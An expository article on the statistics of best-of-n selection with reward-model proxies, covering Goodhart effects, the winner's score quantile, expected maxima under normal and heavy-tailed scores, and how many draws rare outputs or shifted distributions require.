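# How far best-of-n selection can reach into a generator's tails

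## Best-of-n selection, proxy scores and tails

Best-of-n selection gets a better result from a random source without changing the source. It draws n outputs, scores each one, and keeps the highest-scoring one. The method is also called rejection sampling or reranking. It suits language models well because they can give a different answer each time they run on the same question.

*WebGPT* (2021) is an early case of best-of-n selection. OpenAI's researchers built a language model that answers questions with the help of a web browser. For each question, they sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers and returned the one that a reward model scored highest. They trained the reward model on comparisons between answers, and it gives a single score to a question and an answer with its references. Suppose a user asks why leaves turn red in autumn, n is 4, and the reward model scores the four answers 0.3, 1.9,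 −0.4 and 1.1. The user receives only the second answer. This selection does not change the language model itself.

Best-of-n selection is simple, but it can compete with reinforcement learning, which trains the language model itself towards high-scoring answers. In a later post on the mathematics of the method, OpenAI reported that WebGPT did better with the best of 64 answers than with reinforcement learning, and that even the best of 4 gave a significant gain in human preference.

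Developers used best-of-n selection widely in 2025 and 2026. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it reported that single attempts solved 77.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. The figure rose to 82.0% when the company ran several attempts in parallel, threw out those that broke existing tests, and used a scoring model to choose among the rest. Wang and Ying (2026), in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, drew up to 128 pictures per prompt. On a hard set of prompts, such as one for two flamingos and five pink rabbits, the average score of an unmodified image generator rose from 0.18 for a single picture to 0.69 for the best of 128. *FUSE* (2026), a paper on combining several scoring models, notes that language model training now also uses the same steps of sampling and imperfect scoring.

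Some uses fit the description only loosely. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a model working at a computer terminal proposed 4 or 8 candidate actions at every step, and a stronger model picked the one to carry out. Each step is a best-of-n selection, but each choice changes the situation in which the model proposes its next actions, so the calculations below apply to one step and not to the whole task. In 2025, OpenAI gave its coding agent Codex a Best-of-N option in which the user chooses among the responses (forum notice, *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*). The code editor Cursor has a command of the same name that runs one task on several different models.

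### The terms

The *generator* is the fixed source of candidate outputs. In WebGPT, it is the language model given one particular question. The *base distribution* is the generator's probability distribution over all possible outputs. The *pool* is the n outputs drawn independently for one selection. Selection is *one-shot* when it happens once and the result does not feed back into the generator.

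The selector ranks candidates by a *proxy score* but wants the one with the highest *true value*. OpenAI's examples of true value are how helpful a response is and how accurate a claim is, which a person can judge only by careful checking. Using a reward model takes less effort, but the model can be wrong. In the autumn leaves example, the answer that scored 1.9 might be fluent but false, and the one that scored 1.1 might be correct. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes selection as a contest that succeeds only if the best-scoring correct answer in the pool beats the best-scoring incorrect one. A larger pool is more likely to contain a correct answer, but it also gives incorrect answers more chances at a very high score.

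The *tail* of a distribution is its far end, where values are rare. A light tail falls off at least exponentially fast. The normal distribution has a light tail. A normal score is more than 2 standard deviations above the mean about once in 44 draws, and more than 4 above it about once in 32,000. A heavy tail falls off more slowly than exponentially. In a Pareto distribution where the chance of exceeding x is 1/x², a score exceeds 2 once in 4 draws and 4 once in 16.

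An output can be rare without being in the tail of the score distribution. A language model might answer in Latin verse once in 10,000 draws, and the reward model might give those answers middling scores. The *base probability*, p, of a class of outputs is the chance that a single draw falls in it. For the Latin answers, p is 0.0001.

The *score quantile* of an output is the fraction of the generator's outputs that score no higher than it does. An answer that outscores 99% of the generator's answers to the same question has a quantile of 0.99. Quantiles are easier to compare across questions than raw scores. Reward models learn from comparisons between answers to the same prompt (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026, *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*), so a score of 1.9 may mean quite different things on different questions.

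Two more terms measure how far selection moves the distribution of outputs. The *density ratio* of an output is its probability after selection divided by its probability under the generator. The *KL divergence* is the average of the natural logarithm of that ratio over the selected outputs, and its unit is the nat. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use a generator with only two outputs, equally likely, of which one scores higher. The best of n is the worse output only if all n draws are the worse one, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. With n = 4 the worse output falls from a probability of 1/2 to 1/16, a density ratio of 0.125, and the better one rises to 15/16, a ratio of 1.875. The KL divergence is then

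(15/16)·ln 1.875 + (1/16)·ln 0.125 ≈ 0.46 nats.

OpenAI measures the amount of optimization by the KL divergence of the selected outputs from the generator's distribution. If a selector keeps drawing until an output lands in the top 1%, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a pattern found in past data tends to break down when someone starts using it as a means of control. The more familiar version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Neither version explains how this happens. Scott Garrabrant's post *Goodhart Taxonomy* separated four mechanisms, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) developed further. The paper defines a Goodhart effect as a case where optimization causes the statistical relationship between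 a goal and its proxy to collapse.

*Regressional Goodhart* can arise from noise alone. If the proxy score is the true value plus a random error, selecting for a high score also selects for a large error. Suppose the true value and the error are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An output that scores 4 then has an expected true value of 2, because on average half of the score is error. More selection still helps in this model, but by less than the score suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. It describes this variant as the easiest to deal with, because Bayes' rule gives how much to discount the score.

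In *extremal Goodhart*, selection moves into a region where the proxy takes extreme values and its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the two variants to that between interpolation and extrapolation. The basketball example can also illustrate this. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, stood 2.72 metres because of a pituitary disorder, and what holds for two-metre players is no guide to a case like his.

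Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways an extremal failure can happen. In the first, the rule connecting proxy and goal is the same everywhere, but someone learned it from too narrow a range. Suppose an output with score s has true value s − s³/100. Between −1 and 1 the cubic term never exceeds 0.01, so nobody who looked only there would notice it. But the true value stops rising at a score of about 5.8 and falls back to zero at 10. In the second, the rule itself changes at some boundary. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit, so the usual relation between measured speed and storm damage fails just when the damage is greatest.

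The other two variants, causal and adversarial, require someone to intervene in the system or an agent with different goals to act on it. One-shot selection from a fixed generator involves neither, unless someone has already trained the generator against the same proxy score. That leaves regressional and extremal failure, and extremal failure depends on how far into the tail selection reaches.

### The quantile of the winner

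Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every score, or replacing it with its exponential, leaves the winner unchanged. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) build on this in *Whether or Where?*. The winner's quality depends on the proxy's ranking of the outputs, not on the scale of its scores, so the analysis can replace each score with its quantile.

Assume for now that no two outputs tie. By the definition of the quantile, a single draw has a quantile of at most u with probability u. The winner's quantile is at most u only if all n draws have quantiles of at most u, and since the draws are independent this has probability

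u × u × … × u = uⁿ.

The winner's quantile has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, the slope of its cumulative distribution function uⁿ. Its mean is the integral of u·n·uⁿ⁻¹ from 0 to 1, which is n/(n+1).

The winner's mean score quantile, n/(n+1), can also be found without calculus. If we add one fresh draw to the pool, all n+1 outputs come from the same generator, so each is equally likely to score highest. The fresh draw is therefore the highest with probability 1/(n+1), and the original winner beats it with probability n/(n+1). Since an output's score quantile is its probability of beating a fresh draw, the winner's mean quantile is also n/(n+1). *OrderGrad* (2026) gives the general rule that the j-th lowest of n draws has a mean quantile of j/(n+1). The mean quantiles therefore divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal steps, with the winner's one step below 1.

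The chance that the winner comes from the top 1% of the generator's outputs is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 47% for n = 64.

| n | Mean quantile of the winner | Winner from top 10% | Winner from top 1% | Winner from top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.800 | 34% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 0.941 | 81% | 15% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 0.985 | 99.9% | 47% | 6.2% |
| 128 | 0.992 | over 99.9% | 72% | 12% |

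The expression n·uⁿ⁻¹ is also the density ratio of an output at quantile u, as *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves. With n = 64, selection makes an output at quantile 0.99 about 34 times likelier than under the generator. Outputs below quantile 0.936 become less likely, and an output of median score is almost never selected.

The smooth formula needs a small correction when scores tie. A test that a program either passes or fails gives only two scores, so quantiles jump instead of running smoothly from 0 to 1. Beirami and colleagues give the exact probability that selection returns a particular output as Fⁿ − Gⁿ, where F is the fraction of the generator's outputs that score no higher and G is the fraction that score strictly lower. For the worse of the two equally likely outputs, F is 1/2 and G is 0, so the probability is again 1/2ⁿ. The smooth formula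 is close enough when each output is very improbable, as with answers a paragraph long, and scores seldom tie.

Extremal failures are hard to notice in advance because selection concentrates on outputs with the highest proxy scores. Suppose every output has a true value of 1 except those in the top 1% by proxy score, which have a true value of 0. The generator's average true value is 0.99, so a test on ordinary outputs would hardly show the defect, but the average for the best of 64 is 0.53. Gui and colleagues similarly criticize the usual measures of reward models, such as how often the model prefers the better of two answers, because these average over outputs that selection almost never picks.

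The winner's quantile is the same for every generator and every proxy, so it doesn't determine how high the winner scores. At quantile 0.99, a normal score is 2.3 standard deviations above its mean, while the Pareto score described above has reached 10. In the cubic example, true value turns down at a score of 5.8. A standard normal score reaches 5.8 about once in 250 million draws and the Pareto score does so in 3% of them, so selection would routinely reach this flaw in the proxy with Pareto scores but not with normal ones. For normal scores, the best of n grows only about as fast as the square root of 2 ln n.

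Selection is also limited to outputs that are in the pool, and a class of outputs with base probability p takes about 1/p draws to appear. A pool of 64 contains one of the Latin answers about 0.6% of the time, and even a reward model that scores Latin highly can't raise that figure.

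## Computing the expected score of the best of n draws

The winner's quantile depends only on n, but its score also depends on how the generator's scores are distributed. The usual starting point is a normal distribution, here with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The expected maximum, E[M], is the average of the highest score, M, over many pools of n scores.

### An upper bound for normal scores

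E[M] is at most σ√(2 ln n). *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) proves this in a few lines, using a positive number λ whose value is chosen at the end.

The exponential curve bends upwards, so the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials (Jensen's inequality):

e^(λE[M]) ≤ E[e^(λM)].

The highest score is one of the n scores, so e^(λM) is one of the n positive terms e^(λX₁), …, e^(λXₙ) and cannot exceed their sum:

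E[e^(λM)] ≤ E[e^(λX₁)] + … + E[e^(λXₙ)].

For a normal score with mean 0, each term on the right equals e^(λ²σ²/2), so the sum is n·e^(λ²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

E[M] ≤ (ln n)/λ + λσ²/2.

This holds for every positive λ, and the right side is smallest at λ = √(2 ln n)/σ, where the two terms are equal and sum to σ√(2 ln n). For n = 1,000 and σ = 1, each term is 1.86 and the bound is 3.72.

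The proof doesn't assume independence, so the bound also covers answers that share an opening paragraph, although the best of a pool of near-copies will fall well short of it. For independent draws, the same paper cites a lower bound of σ√(ln n)/√(π ln 2), which is exact at n = 2 (0.564σ) but much too low at n = 1,000 (1.78σ). Both bounds grow as √(ln n), so the expected maximum of independent draws must as well.

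### Accurate values

The upper bound overstates the expected best score, even when n is large. For uncorrelated scores the bound is tight to leading order, as *On the Role of Channel Capacity in Learning Gaussian Mixture Models* (2022) notes, which means that the ratio of the true value to the bound approaches 1 as n grows. But the ratio rises slowly, from 0.72 at n = 10 to 0.95 at n = 10 billion.

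The exact value comes from an integral. For σ = 1, write φ for the normal density and Φ for the fraction of scores below a given point. Any of the n draws can be the highest, and if it lands at x, the other n − 1 must all lie below x. So

E[M] = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx.

A computer evaluates this easily. At n = 1,000, Grossmann (2022), in *Distribution of the maximum of random variables*, gets 3.241436.

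The gap between this value and the bound of 3.72 comes mostly from a term in ln ln n. To find it, let u be the score that one output in n exceeds. For large u, the fraction of normal scores above u is close to φ(u)/u. Setting that equal to 1/n, taking logarithms and doubling gives

u² ≈ 2 ln n − 2 ln u − ln 2π.

As a first approximation u² is 2 ln n, so 2 ln u is about ln 2 + ln ln n. Substituting that back gives

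u² ≈ 2 ln n − ln ln n − ln 4π,

and the square root of the right side is approximately √(2 ln n) − (ln ln n + ln 4π)/(2√(2 ln n)). The expected maximum lies slightly above u, by about γ/√(2 ln n), where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. The result is

E[M] ≈ √(2 ln n) − (ln ln n + ln 4π − 2γ)/(2√(2 ln n)).

At n = 1,000 the correction lowers the estimate by 0.445, from 3.717 to 3.272. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, prove this expansion with one further term. They also argue that people should stop using √(2 ln n) unless n is enormous. At n = 50 that approximation gives 2.80, but the exact value is 2.25. The expected maximum doesn't reach 2.80 until n is about 230.

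A simpler rule recommended for practical use is to take the normal score that a fraction 0.5615/n of outputs exceeds (0.5615 is e^(−γ)). This gives 2.28 at n = 50 and 3.86 at n = 10,000, where the exact value is 3.85. Any spreadsheet with an inverse normal function can compute it. For n up to 100 million, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the formula (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴, which is accurate to within about 0.01.

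| n | Exact E[M] | √(2 ln n) | With log-log correction | Added by the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 0.75 | |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 1.63 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 2.56 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 3.27 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 3.87 | 0.61 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 4.80 | 4.40 | 0.53 |
| 1 million | 4.86 | 5.26 | 4.88 | 0.48 |
| 10 million | 5.30 | 5.68 | 5.31 | 0.44 |
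| 100 million | 5.71 | 6.07 | 5.72 | 0.41 |
| 1 billion | 6.09 | 6.44 | 6.10 | 0.38 |
| 10 billion | 6.45 | 6.79 | 6.45 | 0.36 |

*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page that compares a dozen ways of computing the expected maximum of n normal draws, lists exact values for every n up to 200. These include 1.03 for n = 4, 1.77 for n = 16 and 2.34 for n = 64, all in standard deviations above the mean.

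The expected best score is the mean plus the table value times the standard deviation. If a reward model's scores for answers to a question have mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.9, the best of 64 averages 0.4 + 0.9 × 2.34 = 2.51. The standard deviation must be measured over answers to the same question. Suppose scores across all questions have a standard deviation of 2, mostly because some questions get higher scores than others, while answers to any one question have a standard deviation of 1. Best-of-64 selection then raises the expected score by 2.34. Using the standard deviation across all questions would give 4.69, which is too high because selection only chooses among answers to the same question.

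Each tenfold increase in n raises the expected best score by less than the one before. The normal tail falls off roughly as e^(−x²/2), so raising the threshold from x to x + d makes scores above it rarer by a factor of at least e^(xd). A factor of 10 therefore moves the threshold by at most 2.3/x, which is about 0.38 at x = 6. The early draws add far more. Four draws give 44% of the gain from 64, while going from 64 to 128 adds 0.25 standard deviations. Gui and colleagues advise pursuing these √(ln n) gains only when draws take little compute.

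When scores are normal, the best score M varies little around its average from pool to pool. Its standard deviation is 0.59 at n = 10, 0.35 at n = 1,000 and 0.25 at n = 1,000,000. At n = 1,000, only 3% of pools have a best score above 4, and 0.03% have one above 5.

### From a target score to a number of draws

Someone worried about extreme scores can run the calculation in reverse, from a score to the n needed to reach it. About 0.135% of normally distributed scores are more than 3 standard deviations above the mean, or one draw in 740 on average.

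| Score, in standard deviations | Draws per output above it | Draws found by inverting √(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 740 | 90 |
| 4 | 32,000 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 3.5 million | 270,000 |
| 6 | 1 billion | 66 million |

Raising the target score from 3 to 4 multiplies the number of draws by 43, from 4 to 5 by 110, and from 5 to 6 by 290. The last column shows how much a small error in the score changes the number of draws. The bound is only about 0.35 too high near a score of 6, but inverting it for that score gives 66 million draws, for which the expected maximum is about 5.6. The expected maximum of 740 draws is 3.15, slightly above the target of 3, because a pool of that size contains a score above 3 more often than not.

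If a proxy score is reliable up to 6 standard deviations, it seems from these numbers that no realistic pool will get past the reliable range. This assumes that the scores are normal and that a standard deviation of the score is a meaningful unit.

### Scores that are not normal

Real reward-model scores are often not normally distributed. Yano and colleagues scored the language model Pythia-12B's answers to competition mathematics problems and tested whether several standard distributions fitted the scores. With the reward model RAMO, a normal distribution passed the test for 47% of the sets of scores from correct answers and 5% of the sets from incorrect ones. A skewed bell-shaped distribution with heavier tails passed for 81% of the correct sets.

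The misfit can go in either direction. For incorrect answers that Llama 3 8B gave to school-level word problems, the upper tail of the scores was shorter than the lower tail under all six reward models. For incorrect answers from Pythia-12B on the competition problems, the upper tail was longer under four of the six. The normal table can therefore overestimate the best score for one generator and underestimate it for another.

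Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, covers the general case. Its main result is the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, which Fisher and Tippett published in 1928 and Gnedenko completed in 1943. The theorem concerns the highest of n independent draws, after subtracting one number that depends on n and dividing by another. If the distribution of the result approaches a fixed shape with some spread as n grows, that shape must be one of three types, named after Gumbel, Fréchet and Weibull. The two numbers show how the maximum grows with n. The theorem is often compared to the central limit theorem, which plays the same role for averages. Hansen (2020), in *The Three Extreme Value Distributions*, explains for physicists how the distribution of the individual draws determines the type.

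**Gumbel.** Exponential scores are the easiest example. The chance of exceeding x is e^(−x), and both the mean and the standard deviation are 1. Think of the n scores as the lifetimes of n light bulbs that fail at random at a constant rate. The first failure comes after 1/n on average, the next after a further 1/(n − 1), and so on until one bulb remains, which lasts a further 1. The expected maximum is therefore

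1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.577.

For exponentially distributed scores with mean 1, the expected best of 1,000 draws is 7.49, and each further tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3. The chance that all n scores are below ln n + x is (1 − e^(−x)/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−e^(−x)) as n grows. The best score minus ln n therefore approaches a Gumbel distribution.

Normal scores belong to the same type, but they approach the limit slowly. Yano and colleagues found that the Gumbel approximation for normal scores was still off by 3–4% on average at n = 32, so their early-stopping rule always takes at least 32 draws.

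In the Pareto distribution of the previous section, the chance of exceeding x is 1/x², so on average one output in n exceeds √n. The chance that the highest of n scores is below x√n is (1 − 1/(nx²))ⁿ. As n grows, this approaches exp(−1/x²), a Fréchet distribution. For large n, the expected maximum is about 1.77√n, or 56 at n = 1,000. Each tenfold increase in n multiplies it by about 3.16.

The average best score is a poor guide to any one pool here. At n = 1,000, half of all pools have a best score below 38, while one in ten has a best score above 97. The standard deviation is no help as a unit either, because it is infinite for this distribution. Heavier tails can make even the expected maximum infinite, as with the Cauchy distribution. For that case, DasGupta and colleagues use the median of the maximum, which grows in direct proportion to n and is about 459 at n = 1,000.

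In the **Weibull** case, scores have a ceiling. For example, a reward model that outputs the estimated probability that an answer is correct can't score above 1. If scores are uniform between 0 and 1, each score equals its own quantile, so the expected maximum is n/(n+1), or 0.999 at n = 1,000. Each tenfold increase in n then closes about nine tenths of the remaining gap. The gap closes more slowly if scores become rarer towards the ceiling. If the probability of scoring within y of the ceiling is y², the expected maximum of 1,000 draws is 0.972.

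| Scores | Type | Growth of the expected maximum | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Gumbel | about √(2 ln n) | 3.24 | 3.85 |
| Exponential | Gumbel | about ln n | 7.49 | 9.79 |
| Pareto, tail 1/x² | Fréchet | about 1.77√n | 56 | 177 |
| Uniform on 0 to 1 | Weibull | 1 − 1/(n+1) | 0.9990 | 0.9999 |

The three types only roughly match the division into light and heavy tails. A log-normal score, which is the exponential of a normal score, has a heavy tail but belongs to the Gumbel type. Its expected maximum grows faster than any power of ln n and more slowly than any power of n. In a simulation on the page *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the best of 10,000 normal scores averaged 3.85 and the best of 10,000 log-normal scores averaged 49.7.

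### The same selection on a different scale

A log-normal score is the exponential of a normal score, so those two simulated averages could describe the same proxy. Exponentiating a reward model's normal scores would raise the average best score of 10,000 draws from about 4 to about 50, but it would not change which draw wins because, as the previous section noted, an increasing function preserves the ranking.

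The same trick connects every row of the table above. Let x be a normal score and v the fraction of outputs that score higher. Then 1 − v has a uniform distribution, −ln v an exponential one, and 1/√v the Pareto one. Each of these rises whenever x rises. For a pool of four answers the conversion looks like this:

| Answer | Normal | Uniform | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.500 | 0.69 | 1.4 |
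| B | 1 | 0.841 | 1.84 | 2.5 |
| C | 2 | 0.977 | 3.78 | 6.6 |
| D | 3 | 0.999 | 6.61 | 27 |

D wins in every column, and it would also win on scales where the best score hardly grows. The expected maximum of the original Pareto score rises from 56 at n = 1,000 to about 1,770 at n = 1,000,000. If we take the logarithm of that score, add 1 and take the logarithm again, the expected maximum rises only from about 1.5 to 2.1. Adding a constant to a score or multiplying it by a positive constant doesn't change its growth measured in standard deviations, but a nonlinear rescaling can produce almost any growth rate.

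So the growth rate depends on the units of the score, and for a learned reward model those units are a largely arbitrary result of training. Jacobson and colleagues faced this problem when weighing a better answer against the time it takes to generate. It is unclear what subtracting a time penalty from a raw score would mean, so they convert every score to its quantile, which lets them use the same penalty settings for different tasks.

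The inverted table is therefore less reassuring than it seemed. If scores are standard normal and every output scoring above 2 is worthless, the best of 64 draws is worthless 77% of the time. The slow growth of the normal maximum gives no protection, because 2.3% of outputs already score above 2. Compressing the score with logarithms until its maximum looks almost flat leaves the figure at 77%, because the ranking of the outputs doesn't change.

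The cubic example in the previous section is consistent with this. In that example, a flaw at a score of 5.8 was out of reach with normal scores and easy to reach with Pareto scores because the two proxies placed it at different points in the ranking. Converting the normal score to the Pareto scale moves the flaw from 5.8 to about 16,000, and still only one output in 250 million scores above it.

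Growth rates do carry information when the units matter. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on making best-of-n selection more cautious, applies the bound to the true value. If the true values of a generator's outputs are normal, no way of choosing among n of them can gain more than √(2 ln n) standard deviations on average. A perfect selector gains 2.34 standard deviations with 64 draws and 4.86 with a million. This limits the benefit of selection but not the harm, which depends on what fraction of the generator's outputs are bad and how highly the proxy ranks them. The units also matter when the score is the true value plus an error in the same units, because the tail of the error then helps determine whether more draws raise or lower the true value of the selected output.

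## Computing how many draws a rare output needs

Suppose a class of outputs has base probability p. A single draw misses the class with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The pool therefore contains at least one output from the class with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), so the chance that the pool contains at least one such output depends almost entirely on np, the average number it contains. Setting e^(−np) to 1/2 gives np = ln 2, so 0.69/p draws give an even chance, 1/p draws give 63%, and 3/p draws give 95%. For the answers in Latin verse, which have a base probability of 0.0001, these chances take about 6,900, 10,000 and 30,000 draws.

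Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) applies the rule to a simplified version of a hard mathematics problem. If a solution takes ten steps and an AI model gets each one right with probability 1/2, p is 1/1,024, and 709 attempts give an even chance of solving the problem.

The chance is also at most np, because the probability that at least one of n events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities. This bound holds even when the draws are not independent, and for independent draws it is nearly exact when np is small.

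| Base probability | np for n = 64 | Exact chance for n = 64 | Draws for a 50% chance | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.4 | 99.9% | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 0.64 | 47% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.064 | 6.2% | 693 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.0064 | 0.64% | 6,932 | 29,956 |

Since selection can only return an output that is in the pool, no scoring rule can beat the numbers in the table. A score that ranks the class above everything else does as well as any rule can, because it returns an output from the class whenever the pool has one. *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (Block and Polyanskiy, 2023) proves a more general limit. However a rule selects from the n draws, even if it chooses partly at random, the probability density of the output it returns is at most n times the generator's. The same bound limits how often selection can return a bad output.

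Changing the generator can help much more than taking more draws. If the prompt asks for Latin verse, p may be close to 1, so one sentence of instruction can help more than 10,000 draws. Epoch AI's comparison of models on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, includes a similar example. In 16 runs, ChatGPT Agent, the only system compared that could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other system solved. GPT-5 solved only one such problem in 32 runs.

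### One exact text and a class of texts

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a text has 300 tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.9, the text has probability 0.9³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Getting that exact text takes about 50 trillion draws on average, or about 1,700 years at a thousand draws a second.

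Each answer of this kind is about equally improbable, yet the model produces one every time it runs. Suppose half of a model's answers about autumn leaves are correct, and each correct wording has probability 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The model then has about 25 trillion correct wordings. A pool of four answers contains at least one of them 94% of the time, although no particular wording is likely to appear.

So p means little until we specify which outputs count as the same. For example, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave AI models 68 open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized, and accepted only proofs that passed a computer check. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra disproved one conjecture, about graphs that are nearly two-colourable, in all six of its attempts. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that the six disproofs used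 three distinct arguments. The class of all valid disproofs therefore has a high base probability, each argument has a lower one, and each exact text has a probability of practically zero.

The difference between a single string and a broad class of outputs matters for extremal Goodhart. A reward model might give an enormous score to one odd string of 20 tokens. If the generator gives each of those tokens a probability of 0.01, the string has probability 10⁻⁴⁰, and no pool of practical size will contain it. Training a model against the same score could find it, because training changes the generator. A class of flaws, such as answers that are fluent but wrong, may have a base probability of 5%, in which case 96% of pools of 64 contain at least one such answer.

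### From a class to a whole distribution

Sometimes the aim is to match a whole distribution, such as the answers a stronger model would write, using only draws from a weaker one. The standard method is rejection sampling, which John von Neumann published in 1951. If M is the largest ratio of the target's density to the generator's, the sampler accepts each draw with probability equal to that draw's density ratio divided by M. Accepted draws follow the target distribution exactly, and each one takes M draws on average.

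The 1/p rule is a special case of this. If the target is the generator restricted to a class of probability p, the ratio of the target's density to the generator's is 1/p inside the class and 0 outside it, so the maximum ratio, M, is 1/p.

For many targets, M is infinite or too large to be useful. If the generator's scores are standard normal and the target is the same distribution shifted up by m, the density ratio at a score x is e^(mx − m²/2), which grows without limit. The KL divergence of the target from the generator is more useful in these cases because it is an average, so it can be finite when M is not.

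Importance sampling estimates an average over the target distribution by drawing from the generator and weighting each draw by its density ratio. In *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove that about e^KL draws (the exponential of the KL divergence) are necessary and sufficient if the log of the density ratio is usually close to its average. The reason is much the same as for a class. If most of the target's outputs have a density ratio near e^KL, the generator produces such outputs with probability of about e^(−KL), so a sample much smaller than e^KL will usually contain none of them.

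Their theorem also shows how sharp the threshold is. With e^t times as many draws as the threshold, the error is at most about e^(−t/4) times the typical size of the quantity, plus a term for the fluctuations of the log ratio. With e^t times fewer draws than the threshold and t large, the average weight is almost always far below 1, the value it should have.

If the generator produces 100 tosses of a fair coin and the target is 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, each toss adds 0.368 nats to the KL divergence. The total is 36.8 nats, which puts the threshold at about 10¹⁶ draws. The log ratio has a standard deviation of 6.6 nats, so the threshold holds only to within a factor of several hundred. Chatterjee and Diaconis compare the threshold with the older method of computing the variance of the estimate, which gives 3 × 10²¹ draws. Because the KL divergence adds up over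 independent tosses, 200 tosses would need about 10³² draws. Similarly, a small change that runs through every sentence of a long answer can require far more draws than one large change at the start.

Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, gives a shorter argument that e^KL draws are necessary. Importance sampling replaces the equal weights 1/n on n draws with unequal ones. The KL divergence of any set of weights from equal weights is at most ln n, and it equals ln n when a single draw has all the weight. If the target's KL divergence from the generator is well above ln n, no weighting of n draws can imitate the target.

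### The square-root law again

For the normal curve moved up by m, the log of the density ratio is mx − m²/2. Scores in the target average m, so the log ratio averages m² − m²/2, and the KL divergence is m²/2. The move therefore costs about

e^(m²/2) draws.

Setting n = e^(m²/2) and solving for m gives m = √(2 ln n), the bound on the expected best score from the previous section. To leading order, moving a whole normal distribution up by m standard deviations takes about as many draws as finding one score near m.

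For m = 3 the formula gives 90 draws, which is too low, as it was in the previous section. Half of the moved distribution lies above 3, but only one in 740 of the generator's draws scores that high. Selection can raise a probability by at most a factor of n, so it needs at least 370 draws to return a score above 3 half of the time. Solving 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1/2 gives the exact number, 513. The log ratio has a standard deviation of m = 3 nats, so Chatterjee and Diaconis's result allows an error of this size. Sanz-Alonso's theorem gives a lower necessary number than the formula, 50 draws, because it allows errors of 0.1 in two quantities.

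### When the average divergence misleads

The condition about the log ratio staying near its average is easy to overlook. Suppose the target puts 10% of its probability on a class with a base probability of one in a billion and otherwise matches the generator. The KL divergence is only

0.1·ln(0.1/10⁻⁹) + 0.9·ln 0.9 ≈ 1.75 nats,

and e^1.75 is about 6. Six draws produce something that looks like the target 90% of the time, but they almost never contain the rare class. Raising the rare class to just 5% takes at least 50 million draws, by the np bound.

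Block and Polyanskiy's theorems cover such cases. They bound the number of draws a selection rule needs before the distribution of its output is within ε of the target in *total variation*. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any class of outputs. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, e^(KL/ε) draws are always enough. The method sets aside the outputs with the largest density ratios, which carry little of the target's probability, and runs rejection sampling on the rest.

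They also prove that for some targets nothing much better is possible. For any KL divergence D that isn't very small and any tolerance ε of at most 1/4, they construct a generator and a target that need at least ½·e^(D/2ε) draws. With D = 1.75 and ε = 0.05, this is about 20 million. As in the example above, the target puts a small part of its probability on a class that the generator almost never produces.

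The KL divergence alone is therefore not enough to determine whether n draws can imitate a target. At a divergence of 1.75 nats, imitation might take a handful of draws or tens of millions, depending on whether the difference is spread evenly over the target or concentrated in a rare part of it.

### Experiments with many draws

Researchers can test the 1/p rule on problems whose answers a computer can check. They draw many answers to each problem and measure *coverage*, the fraction of problems with at least one correct answer among the draws. Coverage, also called pass@n in work on programming, is the accuracy best-of-n selection would achieve with a perfect scoring rule.

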